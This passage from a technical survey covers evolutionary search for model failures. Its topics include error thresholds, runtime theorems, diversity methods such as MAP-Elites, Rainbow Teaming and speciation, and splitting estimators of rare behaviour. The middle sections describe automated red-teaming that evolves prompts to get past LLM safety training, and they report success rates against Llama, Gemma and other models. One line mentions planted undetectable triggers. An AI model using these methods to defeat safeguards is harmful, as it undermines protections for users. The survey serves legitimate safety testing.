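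A population can also be too small to keep the best sequence, even when mutation is rare. *Critical population and error threshold on the sharp peak landscape* (Cerf, 2012) gives the minimum size in its model as the sequence length times ln κ / ln σ, where κ is the alphabet size and σ is the best sequence's fitness advantage. For bit strings and an advantage of 4, the minimum is half the sequence length. This result describes the population after unlimited time, so a short search can succeed with fewer candidates.

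### How elitism changes the threshold

Elitism keeps at least one unmutated member of A in the population, provided that members of A score highest and the scores are reliable. The target mass then can't fall to zero, whatever the mutation rate. But elitism doesn't make the rest of the population gather in A. If Rq is below 1, the number of members settles at about

1 / (1 − Rq),

as long as this is small compared with the population. For R = 4 and q = 0.2, that is five members, including the elite one. They make up 5% of a population of 100 and 0.5% of a population of 1,000.

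Elitism is enough for a tester who wants one failure, because the elite candidate stays available as a parent and the search keeps trying changes to it. Elitism also permits larger mutations, which may help explain why Art-Attack works well with more random changes when progress stalls. A tester who wants most of the population to show the failure still needs Rq to be well above 1.

Rudolph's result that a search without elitism eventually loses its best candidate applies even at mutation rates far below the error threshold. *Introduction to the statistical theory of Darwinian evolution* calls this "stochastic escape". If mutation can't recreate the master sequence, chance will eventually remove every copy, however large the sequence's advantage, though this may take a very long time. Cerf proves that when π is above 1, the time until the whole population falls below a level that many members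 had reached typically grows exponentially with population size.

### Slightly too much mutation, exponentially more time

Most theorems about search time concern strings of n bits. Mutation flips each bit with probability χ/n, so a copy has χ flips on average and has none with probability close to e^(−χ). The *reproductive rate*, α, is the average number of times the search picks a given candidate as a parent in one generation. A search time is *polynomial* if it grows no faster than some fixed power of n. An *exponential* time, such as 2^n, grows much faster. For n = 100, n³ is a million, while 2^n is about 10^30.

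When Rq is below 1, a population can't keep a target-set member that it has found. Per Kristian Lehre proved in 2010 that a search in this position may also take exponential time to find one. Doerr (2020), in *Lower Bounds for Non-Elitist Evolutionary Algorithms via Negative Multiplicative Drift*, simplified the proof and gave explicit numbers. The result covers searches that use selection and mutation but no elitism or crossover, and scores with a single best string. If no candidate near that string has a reproductive rate above α, and

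α < e^χ

by a fixed margin, the expected search time is exponential in n. This is the same condition as Rq < 1, with α in place of R and e^(−χ) in place of q.

Close to the best string, nearly all the bits are already right, so most flips move a candidate farther away. This kind of movement is called *negative drift*. Doerr gives each candidate a weight that grows by a constant factor with every bit closer to the best string. In each generation, the total weight of the candidates near the best string shrinks on average, apart from a small inflow from farther away. A candidate that matched the best string would have a weight far above the usual total, so the population very rarely contains one.

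Suppose a search flips one bit per copy on average, keeps the best half of its children as parents, and works on strings of 500 bits. Then α is 2 and e^χ is about 2.72. Doerr calculates that the search needs more than 13 million evaluations on average, whatever the score and the population size. For 1,000 bits, the same formula gives about 17 quadrillion. Both figures are lower limits, and the true times may be much longer. If the search kept the best third instead, the result would no longer apply, because α would be 3, which is greater than e^χ.

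Proportional selection easily falls below the limit. *On Non-Elitist Evolutionary Algorithms Optimizing Fitness Functions with a Plateau* (Eremeev, 2020) studies it using a score equal to the number of ones in a string, except in a flat region near the maximum. In a sufficiently large population, about half of all bits are ones, so the best string scores only about twice the average and α is at most about 2. The search therefore takes exponential time if χ is above ln 2 (about 0.69). It takes polynomial time if mutation is so rare that only about one copy in n changes.

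Stronger selection can also make a search slower. Lehre and Yao (2010), in *On the Impact of Mutation-Selection Balance on the Runtime of Evolutionary Algorithms*, constructed a problem that takes exponential time when selection is either too weak or too strong. A candidate's score is mostly the number of ones before its first zero. Their search ranks the candidates and gives the best one η copies on average, with η between 1 and 2.

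On this problem, a candidate becomes more fragile as it improves. If a fraction ξ of the string consists of leading ones, a copy keeps them all with probability e^(−χξ). The top of the population therefore stops advancing where η e^(−χξ) = 1, or

ξ = ln η / χ.

Rq reaches 1 at this point. Lehre and Yao placed the best strings close to those with a fraction σ of leading ones, so the search finds them quickly only if the population settles near that fraction. If η = e^(χσ), the search almost always succeeds in polynomial time.

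For σ = 1/2 and η = 1.5, the right mutation rate is χ = 0.81. Any fixed increase above that makes the search time exponential, because the population stops too early. The time is also exponential below about 0.45, because the population moves past the best strings. The theorem does not cover the rates in between. Lehre and Yao built the problem to show this effect, so the result proves that such sensitivity is possible but does not show how common it is. The right balance of mutation and selection depends on σ, so no single balance suits every problem.

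### The level-based theorem

The results so far mostly show when a search fails. Corus, Dang and colleagues (2016), in *Level-Based Analysis of Genetic Algorithms and Other Search Processes*, give conditions under which it succeeds. Their theorem divides the input space into L levels, A_1 to A_L, with the target set as the last. The search draws the N candidates of each generation independently, from a distribution that depends only on the previous generation. The theorem has three conditions, which use a fixed share γ₀ of the population, between 0 and 1:

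1. **Upgrades are possible.** If at least a share γ₀ of the population is at level j or higher, each new candidate reaches level j + 1 or higher with probability at least z_j.
2. **Small groups grow.** If, in addition, a share of at least γ is already at level j + 1 or higher, where 0 < γ ≤ γ₀, each new candidate lands there with probability at least (1 + δ)γ, for some fixed δ above zero.
3. **The population is large enough.** N ≥ (4 / (γ₀δ²)) ln(128L / (z*δ²)), where z* is the smallest z_j.

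The expected number of candidates that the search creates before one reaches the target set is then at most

(8/δ²) × the sum of [N ln(6δN / (4 + z_jδN)) + 1/z_j] over j = 1, …, L − 1.

The term 1/z_j is the average number of attempts needed for an upgrade. The logarithm comes from the time a small group takes to spread through the population. In the second condition, 1 + δ corresponds to Rq.

The standard example is OneMax, where the score is the number of ones in a string of n bits and the target set contains only the all-ones string. Each possible score is a level. Suppose the search uses tournaments of three without crossover, and χ = 1. If a small share γ of the population is above the current level, a tournament picks one of these candidates with probability about 3γ, and mutation leaves the copy unchanged with probability about 1/e. A new candidate is therefore above that level with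 probability at least about 3γ/e, or 1.10γ, so the second condition holds with δ a little below 0.10. With tournaments of two, this calculation gives only 0.74γ.

For the first condition, a string with j ones has n − j zeros, and mutation flips exactly one of those zeros and nothing else with probability about (n − j)/(en). Upgrades get harder as the number of ones grows, and at the last step only one of the n possible single-bit flips is useful. The third condition requires a population size N of at least a constant times ln n. The theorem then gives a search time of at most a constant times nN, which becomes a constant times n ln n for the smallest allowed population. Independent sampling would need 2^n draws on average, or about 10^150 for 500 bits.

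The constants in the bound are very large. In another example from Corus and colleagues, the candidates are whole numbers from 1 to n and the target is n. The search picks a parent from the best half and then adds 1, subtracts a fixed number or leaves the parent unchanged, with equal probability. For n = 100, the theorem requires a population of 980 and gives an upper bound of about 20 million candidates on the expected search time. But a random starting population of 980 has a more than 99.99% chance of already containing 100. The gap is partly because the theorem holds for every starting population. The theorem is useful for showing how search time grows with problem size, but not for predicting how long a particular search will take.

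*Multiplicative Up-Drift* (Doerr and Kötzing, 2020) improved the theorem for small δ. The time bound and the required population now grow almost in proportion to 1/δ instead of 1/δ². For a search on OneMax with proportional selection and very little mutation, this lowered the proven bound from about n^8 to about n³, ignoring logarithmic factors. However, the constant rose from 8 to 80,000, so going by the constant and the power of δ alone, the new bound is lower only if δ is below 1 in 10,000.

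### How new discoveries die out

The growth factor Rq is an average, and the first member of A can be unlucky. Suppose it leaves a random number of children in A with a Poisson distribution of mean c, and that the same is true of each child. If s is the probability that the whole line eventually dies out, each child's line also dies out with probability s. Averaging over the number of children gives

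s = e^(c(s − 1)),

and the smallest solution is the extinction probability. For c = 2, it is about 20%. For c = 1.2, it is about 69%. If c is 1 or less, the line is certain to die out.

With R = 4, these cases correspond to q = 0.5 and q = 0.3. In the second case, the large-population model predicts that 22% of the population will be in A after selection, but more than two thirds of first discoveries are lost before reaching that share. Much of this loss happens in the first generation, because the first member has a 14% chance of leaving no children in A when c = 2 and a 30% chance when c = 1.2.

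The search can make up for this by finding A again. On average, it takes 1.25 independent discoveries to start a lasting line when c is 2, and 3.2 when c is 1.2. A group with several members is much more likely to last. Two members are enough for a 95% chance of survival when c is 2, and eight when c is 1.2. Doerr and Kötzing describe the same two stages at each new level of a search. The first few members die out repeatedly, and the search has to create them again until chance produces a moderately large group, which then grows steadily.

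If selection is strong enough, these losses usually slow a search by only a constant factor. Doerr (2021), in *Does Comma Selection Help To Cope With Local Optima?*, therefore describes such a search as a slightly slower imitation of an elitist one. The losses matter more when each discovery takes many queries. If reaching A takes 100,000 queries each time, a search with c = 1.2 needs, on average, about 220,000 extra queries before a line lasts. Elitism prevents these losses for the best candidate.

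### Flat and deceptive scores

All these search times depend on whether the score leads towards A. In a *needle-in-a-haystack* problem, every candidate outside A has the same score. Doerr cites a result for a search that keeps one candidate and replaces it with a mutated copy at each step, whatever the score. This search takes about 1.58 × 2^n steps on average to find any single target string, compared with 2^n draws for independent sampling. It takes 58% longer because mutation leaves the string unchanged in about 37% of steps. For 20 bits, where the base rate is about one in a million, the search needs an average of 1.66 million steps and independent sampling needs 1.05 million draws.

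A score can also guide the search well at first and then become flat near the target. Eremeev cites a formula for the case where all strings within r flips of the best string have the same score, except the best string itself. For an elitist search with one candidate, 100 bits and one flip per copy, the formula gives roughly 9,000 evaluations for r = 2, 270,000 for r = 3 and 6.6 million for r = 4. Tournament selection in a population doesn't avoid this growth, and the best limit Eremeev proves for it still rises as n^r, where n is the number of bits.

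A *deceptive* score is worse than a flat one because it rises as candidates move away from the target. An extreme example is a trap function, which leads the search towards the opposite end of the space from the best string. Elitist searches typically take on the order of n^n steps on it, up to a constant factor in the exponent, while the search that ignores scores still takes only about 1.58 × 2^n steps.

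A less extreme case is the jump function. The score rises with the number of ones until k zeros are left, then drops, and reaches its maximum only when all the bits are ones. An elitist search at the edge of the drop has to flip the remaining k zeros at once. For n = 100 and k = 3, this happens about once in 2.7 million attempts with an average of one flip per copy, and about once in 740,000 with an average of three. Without elitism, the higher mutation rate would require a reproductive rate above e³, or about 20.

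Doerr proves that, for a wide range of settings, a search without elitism has no significant advantage on jump functions. Such a search can enter the gap by accepting a worse candidate, but selection then favours going back over continuing to the other side.

The cliff function is a known exception, because once a candidate has passed the drop, the score rises towards the best string. A search without elitism provably takes at most about n^25 evaluations on it, while the same search with elitism almost always takes at least n^(n/4). Both formulas give 10^50 for n = 100, so the advantage appears only in problems that neither search could solve in practice.

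*On the Limitations of the Univariate Marginal Distribution Algorithm to Deception* (Lehre and Nguyen, 2019) describes a problem that misleads some searches more easily than others. A string of n bits is scored in pairs. Each 11 before the first different pair earns two points. That different pair earns one point if it is 00 and none if it is 01 or 10, so changing 00 to 11 one bit at a time first lowers the score. Simple evolutionary searches can flip both bits together, and they solve the problem in time on the order of n³.

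The univariate marginal distribution algorithm replaces the population with a frequency for each bit and draws each bit independently, so it can't record that two ones are valuable together while a single one is harmful. On a problem with this structure, if the algorithm keeps at least 1.4% of its candidates, its expected search time grows exponentially with the number it keeps, so a larger population makes the search slower. In a small set of experiments, a method that also models pairs of bits solved the problem efficiently.

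Language models could produce similar patterns. Suppose a safety-trained model answers mild requests, refuses more explicit ones, and fails only on a rare variant of the explicit ones. A judge that gives refusals the lowest score would draw the search back towards mild requests. ToxSearch's small penalty for refusals reduces this risk. An attacker can also plant triggers that no efficient test detects in a network, which a later section covers.

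### Which assumptions hold for real networks

The tester can make some of these assumptions hold, because the population size, the selection rule and the use of elitism are settings of the search. The theorems for searches without elitism don't apply to most of the attacks described earlier. GenAttack and the one-pixel attack both keep their best candidates, so the error threshold can't make them lose progress. GenAttack's population of six therefore doesn't contradict the minimum sizes given here.

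Most of the theorems also assume that a candidate always gets the same score. Sampled responses make the score vary, and this noise lowers R, which brings the search closer to the threshold.

Experiments also show that some real scores guide the search, unlike a needle-in-a-haystack score. Without that guidance, GenAttack could not have succeeded on all its ImageNet photographs in so few queries. T-MAP's comparison with independent prompts also supports this in every environment except the web browser. But reaching the target set doesn't show that every level has a minimum chance of improvement for every possible population, which the level-based theorem requires.

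Neither that minimum nor the growth condition has been tested for neural networks. The closest figures are ToxSearch's shares of children that became elite, but these are averages over whole runs, and a search can stall at one difficult level even if the average is high. The size and shape of real target sets are also largely unknown. The negative-drift result for a single best string may be far too pessimistic for a language model if many different wordings trigger the same failure, because a mutated copy would then often stay in A.

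Mutation by a language model also has no equivalent of χ, since one instruction to rephrase can change two words or the whole prompt. The tester can instead measure q directly by making 100 mutated copies of a known failure and counting how many still fail. If 50 do, q is about 0.5, with a margin of error of about 10 percentage points. This takes 100 queries if the model's responses don't vary, and more if they do. The estimate applies only to failures like the one tested, so the test is worth repeating with several different ones. The tester can estimate R from the search's records by comparing how often members and non-members of A survive. If qR is close to 1 or below it, the population will not gather in A without gentler mutation or stronger selection.

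## Keeping different kinds of failure in the population

A population that has gathered in the target set usually consists of many versions of one failure. Several methods change the selection rules so that different kinds of failure can survive together.

### Why one kind of failure takes over

Suppose a population is split evenly between two families of inputs that exploit different weaknesses in a model, and the first family leaves 5% more copies per generation. By the odds rule, it makes up 92% of the population after 50 generations and 99% after 100. A family can have an advantage even when both score the same. If mutated copies keep the failure 60% of the time in the first family and 50% in the second, the first grows 1.2 times as fast and reaches 97% after 20 generations. The population therefore tends to settle on the failure that best survives rewording, which may not be the most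 harmful one.

Exactly equal families don't last either, because one eventually dies out by chance. If every new candidate copies a random parent, two equal families in a population of N coexist for about 2N ln 2 generations on average. That is about 140 generations for a population of 100 and about eight for GenAttack's population of six.

*Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites* (Mouret and Clune, 2015) describes simulated soft robots that evolved different ways of moving in separate runs, though most robots within a run were alike. According to Mouret and Clune, searches still tend to settle early on one or a few good solutions, even when they raise the mutation rate as progress stalls or select for genetic differences. *The Benefits of Population Diversity in Evolutionary Algorithms* (2018), a survey of mathematical results, found that a mechanism for maintaining diversity that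 works on one problem may fail on another.

### One best candidate per cell

*MAP-Elites*, which produced the evolved images that fooled AlexNet, limits competition to similar candidates. The tester chooses a few *descriptors*, measurable properties such as a prompt's length or topic, and divides their ranges to form a grid. Each cell holds only the best candidate found so far for its combination of properties. At each step, the search picks a filled cell at random, mutates the candidate in it, and measures the child's score and descriptors. The child enters the cell that matches its descriptors if that cell is empty or holds a candidate with a lower score.

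Suppose a tester wants prompts that make a model's response too long, and counts scores above 0.8 as failures. The descriptors are topic and prompt length. The table shows the grid before and after three children.

| | Cooking | Travel | Tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short prompts | 0.90 | 0.30 | empty → 0.10 |
| Long prompts | 0.50 → 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.20 |

1. The short cooking prompt produces a long one that scores 0.60. It replaces the long cooking prompt that scored 0.50.
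2. The long tax prompt produces a short one that scores only 0.10. It stays because its cell was empty.
3. The short cooking prompt produces another short cooking prompt, which scores 0.88. The search discards it, because the occupant of that cell scores 0.90.

An ordinary search that kept the best five of these eight candidates would have four cooking prompts, one travel prompt and no tax prompts. In the grid, no family can occupy more cells than its descriptors allow. But the grid has a lower target mass, since only one of its six cells holds a failure, and the search mutates the weakest cell as often as the strongest.

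Weak candidates can be useful as *stepping stones*, because a prompt from one cell may need only a small change to become the best in another. Mouret and Clune found that many successful candidates had ancestors in distant parts of the grid. In their test on small neural networks, with 20 runs per method, MAP-Elites filled more cells than an ordinary evolutionary search and found a better single solution. Random sampling filled the second-largest number of cells, ahead of the ordinary search.

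### Rainbow Teaming

*Rainbow Teaming* (Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues, 2024) first applied this approach to adversarial prompts. Its grid has 100 cells, one for each combination of ten risk categories and ten attack styles. The search picks a parent prompt at random, then chooses a different destination cell, favouring cells with low scores. A language model rewrites the parent twice, first for the new category and then for the new style. If the result is too similar to its parent, the search discards it. Otherwise the model under test answers it, and a judge compares that answer with the answer to the cell's current prompt. The cell then stores whichever prompt produced the more unsafe answer.

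If answers are graded on a fixed scale, a prompt with the top grade can never be replaced in its cell, even by a better one. Comparing two answers directly avoids this problem. Samvelyan and colleagues also cite evidence that language models agree with people more often when comparing answers than when grading them.

After 2,000 steps, about 92 of the 100 prompts drew unsafe answers from Llama 2-chat 7B and Llama 3-Instruct 8B, and about 98 did so from two less protected models. Two simpler versions, one that wrote every prompt from scratch and one that mutated prompts only within their own cells, did worse. On average, prompts worked about half as often on other models as on the model they evolved against, but this varied greatly between models. Prompts evolved against Llama 2 worked 64% of the time on Mistral 7B, while those evolved against Mistral worked 1% of the time on Llama 2.

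A full grid could still contain similar prompts. Removing the similarity filter raised the success rate from 92% to 99%, but it also raised a measure of shared wording from 0.42 to 0.79, on a scale from 0 to 1, because the search had reused a few effective prompts in many cells. This was possible because Rainbow Teaming files each new prompt under the category and style specified in the writing model's instructions, whether or not the prompt matches them. The original MAP-Elites instead measures each new solution to decide where it belongs.

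Samvelyan and colleagues also retrained Llama 2-chat 7B to refuse prompts from 12 of these grids. On prompts from three other grids, the attack success rate fell from 92% to 0.3%. A new search against the retrained model still reached 39%, so tests on the old prompts had underestimated how vulnerable the model remained.

*Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* (2025) still measures diversity by risk category and attack style but trains several attacking models, arguing that a single attacker limits the range of both.

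### Two MAP-Elites studies from June 2026

In *Quality-Diversity Evolution for Discovering Diverse Vulnerabilities in LLM Safety*, Mitra (2026) evolved combinations of strategies instead of free text. The grid had 216 cells, one for each combination of six strategies, six ways of encoding the request and six ranges of prompt length. Each run used 30 candidates and up to 30 generations against one of four models, among them GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Responses were scored using a list of refusal phrases: 1 for compliance, 0.4 for an ambiguous answer and 0 for a refusal, although some results also have a score of 0.8. A manual check of 50 responses suggested that the list misjudged about 12%.

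The search filled 36 cells, or 16.7% of the total, and stopped filling new ones after about 20 generations. Every prompt carried the same placeholder request, so prompt length probably couldn't vary much, which would have left many cells out of reach. No attack on Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored above 0.4, and Mitra points out that the model's uniform responses left the search with no differences in score to follow. One encoding appeared among the best attacks on three of the four models, but the study did not test whether attacks transfer by running one model's attacks on another.

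*Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (Mitra, 2026) ran that test on four generations of Google's open Gemma models. It replaced prompt length with the category of harm and used 400 requests from HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests. The grid had 288 cells and allowed for eight categories, but HarmBench has only seven, so 36 cells apparently could never be filled. Each model had three runs of 200 batches, with 50 candidates per batch, and Llama 3.1 8B judged every response.

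The November 2026 revision counts an attack as successful only if the response is harmful and not a refusal. The June version counted every response that wasn't a refusal, and the change makes a large difference.

| Model | Harmful and not refused | Not refused | Harmful, original requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 1 (7B) | 21.3% | 59.4% | 5.2% |
| Gemma 2 (9B) | 19.0% | 45.5% | 5.2% |
| Gemma 3 (12B) | 33.7% | 68.7% | 11.3% |
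| Gemma 4 (31B) | 12.3% | 33.9% | 4.6% |

The first two columns give shares of the prompts in the final grids, averaged over three runs. Gemma 3 had a higher rate than Gemma 2 and Gemma 4 in every run. But with three runs per model, even a complete separation would arise by chance one time in ten, so Mitra withdrew the June version's claims of statistical significance.

When Mitra ran each model's final prompts on the other generations, only 1.4% to 7.9% succeeded. As with ToxSearch's prompts, some drop was likely because the search had selected them for their scores on the original model. But the transferred prompts also did no better overall than the original requests. On Gemma 3, for example, they succeeded 4.5% to 6.7% of the time, compared with 11.3% for the original requests. This comparison is rough because the two sets contain different mixtures of requests, but the evolved changes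 seem to have helped little on models other than the one they evolved against.

The success rates depend heavily on one small judge. Mitra rechecked 52 high-scoring responses with a 70-billion-parameter model, which confirmed 34 of the 46 that the small judge had labelled harmful. Individual runs also varied widely. The success rate for copyright requests on Gemma 4 was 2.8% in two runs and 69.4% in the third, so a tester who ran the search once would probably have missed most of these failures. For some models, one run's grid contained no prompts in one of the harm categories. The grid can preserve only the kinds of failure that the search finds.

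### Rewarding distance from earlier candidates

*Novelty search*, which needs no grid, ignores the score and favours candidates whose behaviour is far from that of their nearest neighbours. It also compares candidates with an archive of earlier ones, since the population might otherwise move back and forth between the same few areas. Because novelty search doesn't follow the score, it can still make progress when the score is deceptive. However, most unusual behaviour is not a failure, and Mouret and Clune report that novelty search works poorly when the space of possible behaviours is very large.

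A later variant adds *local competition*. It rewards a candidate separately for being far from its 15 nearest neighbours and for scoring higher than they do. A mild failure in a little-explored area then doesn't have to outscore a severe one elsewhere.

*Diversity-Guided Search-Based Testing of Large Language Model Applications* (Sorokin, Vasilev and colleagues, 2026) describes each prompt by a list of features, such as topic, politeness and spelling errors, and a language model turns the list into text. The search combines a score for each prompt with a reward for being different from the failures already in an archive. It regularly replaces the weakest prompts with new ones, which are either picked at random or picked from a random batch for being farthest from the archive.

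They tested language models on safety questions, and in-car assistants on navigation and vehicle controls. Each search ran for two hours. To measure variety, they grouped all the failures into clusters with similar prompts and responses, took samples of equal size from each method, and counted how many clusters were represented in each sample.

| Method | Failures, GPT-4o safety test | Clusters reached, GPT-4o safety test | Clusters reached, average over all tests |
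|---|---|---|---|
| Score only | 216 | 58% | 72% |
| Distance reward, random replacements | 96 | 74% | 77% |
| Distance reward, distant replacements | 114 | 69% | 78% |
| Independent sampling | 77 | 76% | 78% |

The reward made the failures more varied but roughly halved their number in the GPT-4o safety test. Independent sampling produced equally varied failures on average, but fewer of them. These percentages compare equally large samples of failures, so they don't show how many clusters each method found in total. The score-only search might have found more clusters because it found more failures.

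### Species

A third approach divides the population into *species*, groups of similar candidates that usually breed among themselves. The tester doesn't need to choose a grid but must decide when two prompts count as similar.

In the earlier study *Diversifying Toxicity Search*, adding species to ToxSearch raised the median score of the ten best prompts from 0.45 to 0.66, and the prompts covered more topics. The 95th percentile of all scores hardly changed, at 0.30 with species and 0.31 without. The study ran each version five times.

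In *Incremental Speciation* (November 2026), Shelar and Desell compared four ways of grouping prompts into species, combining two similarity measures with two grouping rules. One measure compares *embeddings*, lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. The other uses a model trained to recognise *entailment* (one text implying another) and treats two prompts as similar if each appears to imply the other. Under the *leader rule*, a prompt joins a species if it is close enough to that species' best member. Under the *density rule*, it joins if it is close enough to a well-connected member, so a chain of similar prompts can place two prompts with little in common in the same species.

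On a test collection of 3,139 prompts, the chains made species too broad when entailment was used with the density rule. One species held 96% of the prompts assigned to any species, and 81% of species members were off their species' topic. With embeddings and the same rule, only 1.7% were off topic.

Shelar and Desell then ran each version ten times, with 2,000 prompts per run and the same 50 starting prompts. Llama 3.1 8B wrote the prompts and answered them, and OpenAI's moderation service scored the answers for illicit content. Searches normally took both parents from one species. If progress stalled, they took three parents from randomly chosen species. A species that went seven generations without improvement stopped supplying parents.

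| Version | Median score of top 50 prompts | Median number of species | Share in largest species |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embeddings, leader rule | 0.69 | 89 | 4% |
| Embeddings, density rule | 0.80 | 55 | 21% |
| Entailment, leader rule | 0.63 | 60.5 | 7% |
| Entailment, density rule | 0.80 | 2 | 99.5% |
| No species | 0.60 | | |

The density rule has the higher medians, but the runs varied too much to establish an advantage. The 95% interval for its lead over the leader rule runs from −0.004 to 0.315 with entailment, and the interval with embeddings also includes zero. The study gives no interval for the comparison between the density rule and the search without species.

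The diversity of the top 50 prompts, measured with a separate embedding model, fell during the search in every version, and neither grouping rule reliably slowed the fall. Dividing the population into species preserves some weaker groups, but the highest-scoring prompts can still come from a few species.

The two versions with a median of 0.80 had very different populations. Among the groups and single prompts that scored above 0.9, embeddings with the density rule produced 21 species covering 20 topics. Entailment with the density rule produced 70 prompts outside any species. These covered only seven topics, and 34 were associated with a single starting prompt. More species did not reliably mean more variety, since embeddings with the leader rule produced the most species but not consistently more varied top prompts. Shelar and Desell therefore recommend reporting scores, population structure,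 variety of wording and coverage of topics or behaviours together.

### What coverage measures

Mouret and Clune define *coverage* as the share of fillable cells that a run fills, whatever their scores. *Reliability* divides each cell's score by the best score any run has found there, counts empty cells as zero, and averages the results. *Precision* is the same average over filled cells only. Suppose the best known score is 0.9 in all six cells of the small grid above. After the three children, coverage is 100% and reliability is 46%, but only one cell in six contains a failure. If the run had filled only the two cooking cells, coverage would have been 33% and precision 83%. The same search can therefore look thorough or poor if a report gives only one of these numbers.

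All of them depend on the descriptors. In *DeepHyperion*, Zohdinasab, Gambi and colleagues (2021) used MAP-Elites to test a digit classifier and a simulated self-driving car, and chose the descriptors with unusual care. For the digits, they had three people label 630 images with the properties they noticed, then looked for formulas that matched the ratings. The number of light pixels had a correlation of 0.67 with the ratings for boldness. The team dropped smoothness because the labellers often disagreed about it and the best formula had a correlation of only 0.05.

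On the digits, DeepHyperion found failures in more than 100 cells for every pair of descriptors. It averaged at least 1,163 failures per one-hour run, compared with 43 for *DeepJanus*, an earlier tool that looks for pairs of similar inputs of which only one fails. On the driving task, the average number of cells with failures ranged from about 10 to 53, depending on the descriptors. The highest average came from the map that used the car's position in the lane and the variation in its steering, where DeepJanus reached about five cells. The system under test was the same each time, so the fivefold range comes from the choice of descriptors and its effect on the search. The comparison with DeepJanus somewhat favours DeepHyperion, because only DeepHyperion was designed to fill these maps. A recent method for language models, by Sorokin and colleagues, builds on DeepJanus by adapting its replacement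 step.

Different cells can contain similar inputs. Vassiliades and Mouret (2018), in *Discovering the Elite Hypervolume by Leveraging Interspecies Correlation*, argue that the best candidates from all cells are likely to lie in a small part of the input space, because successful solutions have much in common. A grid full of failures could therefore come from a single weakness in the network.

Some testers classify failures by what the system did. For agents trained by reinforcement learning, *The Pursuit of Diversity* (2025) clusters the records of failed runs and counts each cluster as one distinct failure. *DreamTest* (2026) counts new failures separately from distinct failure behaviours, since a slightly altered test may only reproduce a known problem. These counts are closer to what a developer wants to know, but they still depend on how similar two records must be to share a cluster.

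A more direct check would be to repair one failure and see whether the others remain. The retraining experiment in *Rainbow Teaming* did this for whole grids at once. Retraining on one cell at a time would show which cells share a weakness, but it would require training a separate model for each cell.

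## Estimating how rare a behaviour is

A developer with a grid full of failures still doesn't know how probable any of them is. The same loop of selection and mutation can also estimate the base rate p, but both steps have to change.

### Why the final population doesn't reveal the base rate

The balance between selection and mutation depends on the survival ratio R and the retention q, but not on p. With R = 4 and q = 0.5, if the search found inputs that trigger a failure, they would end up as 67% of the population after selection, whether the failure affects one input in a thousand or one in a billion.

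The course of the search gives more information than its final state. Without mutation, a tester can apply the odds rule in reverse to calculate what fraction of the starting candidates were in A. For example, if five rounds with R = 4 have brought the target mass to 50.6%, that fraction was one in a thousand. If the starting candidates came from the reference distribution, the fraction is an estimate of p.

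Mutation normally invalidates the calculation, because it creates members of A at a rate unrelated to the reference distribution. A writing model given the aim of the search might turn one ordinary prompt in ten into a failure, even if only one in a billion was already a failure. To estimate p, a tester therefore has to record how much each round of selection removes and use mutations that leave the reference distribution unchanged.

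### Turning the loop into an estimator

*Splitting* makes both changes. It uses a series of rising score levels, L_1 to L_K, where the last marks the boundary of A. With s for the score and a vertical bar for "given that",

p = P(s ≥ L_1) × P(s ≥ L_2 | s ≥ L_1) × … × P(s ≥ L_K | s ≥ L_{K−1}).

If six levels each let through a tenth of the inputs that passed the previous one, multiplying the six fractions gives a probability of one in a million. A population of 1,000 is large enough to estimate each fraction fairly well, although 1,000 inputs drawn at random would almost never include one that rare.

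Random draws from the reference distribution are enough to estimate the first factor. Estimating the second requires draws from the same distribution restricted to inputs above L_1. The inputs that passed L_1 in the first step are such a sample, but there are only about 100 of them. Copying them restores the sample size without adding information, so mutation has to turn the copies into new inputs that still follow the restricted distribution.

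The usual tool for this is the *Metropolis–Hastings* rule, which accepts some proposed mutations and rejects others. Suppose that inputs X and Y both score above the current level, and that the reference distribution produces X three times as often as Y. A correct population might then hold 300 copies of X and 100 of Y. If mutation proposes to turn every X into Y and every Y into X, the rule accepts all the moves from Y to X but only a third of the moves from X to Y. About 100 copies go each way, and the proportions stay the same. In general, the moves have to satisfy

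η(x) K(x, x′) = η(x′) K(x′, x),

where η is the reference distribution and K(x, x′) is the probability of moving from x to x′. The search also rejects any move that would take a candidate below the current level. In both cases, a candidate whose move fails stays as it was.

In *Fluctuation Analysis of Adaptive Multilevel Splitting*, Cérou and Guyader (2014) trace splitting to 1950s studies of particles and polymers and describe its basic form as a genetic mutation-selection algorithm. Engineers who calculate the chance of structural failure call the adaptive version *subset simulation*. Statisticians treat it as a case of *sequential Monte Carlo*, a family of methods that move a population of samples through a series of distributions.

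*Adaptive multilevel splitting* chooses the levels during the run, since a tester seldom knows in advance where a tenth of the scores will lie. The version in Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018), *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, works as follows:

1. Draw N candidates from the reference distribution and score them.
2. Set the level at the score that a chosen share of the candidates reach, such as the top tenth. If that score is already inside A, use the boundary of A instead.
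3. Multiply the running estimate, which starts at 1, by the share of candidates at or above the level. If the level is the boundary of A, stop.
4. Delete the candidates below the level and copy randomly chosen survivors until there are N again.
5. Apply several Metropolis–Hastings moves to each copy, then score the results and return to step 2.

Unlike a tournament, this procedure gives the best survivor no more copies, on average, than the worst one.

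Eshra and colleagues used almost the same procedure to estimate how often Qwen3-14B, an open model, repeats itself. At each cut they kept the top tenth of 1,000 prompts. The first three cuts were at repetition scores of 0.382, 0.566 and 0.646, and 41% of the next population reached the target of 0.99, so the estimate was 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.41, or 0.00041.

### Bias, error and cost

*Analysis of Adaptive Multilevel Splitting Algorithms in an Idealized Case* (Bréhier, Lelièvre and Rousset, 2014) proves that the estimate is unbiased for any population size, so its average over many runs approaches p. The proof assumes that the search can draw independent candidates from the reference distribution restricted to scores above any level, and that no two candidates have the same score. Metropolis–Hastings moves only approximate such draws. They introduce some bias and leave the candidates correlated,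 and both problems disappear only as the number of moves grows without limit.

The size of the random error is easiest to see when the search removes one candidate at a time. At each step, it replaces the lowest scorer with a fresh candidate from above that score and multiplies the estimate by 1 − 1/N. In the ideal case, the number of steps it takes to reach A follows a Poisson distribution with mean −N ln p. For p = one in a million and N = 1,000, the mean is 13,816 steps. The standard deviation of a Poisson distribution is the square root of its mean, here about 118 steps. Each step changes the estimate by 0.1%, so the estimate is typically off by about 12%. In symbols,

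relative error ≈ √(−ln p / N).

*Central Limit Theorem for Adaptive Multilevel Splitting Estimators in an Idealized Setting* (Bréhier, Goudenège and Tudela, 2018) proves that the same formula holds for large populations when the search removes any fixed number of candidates per step.

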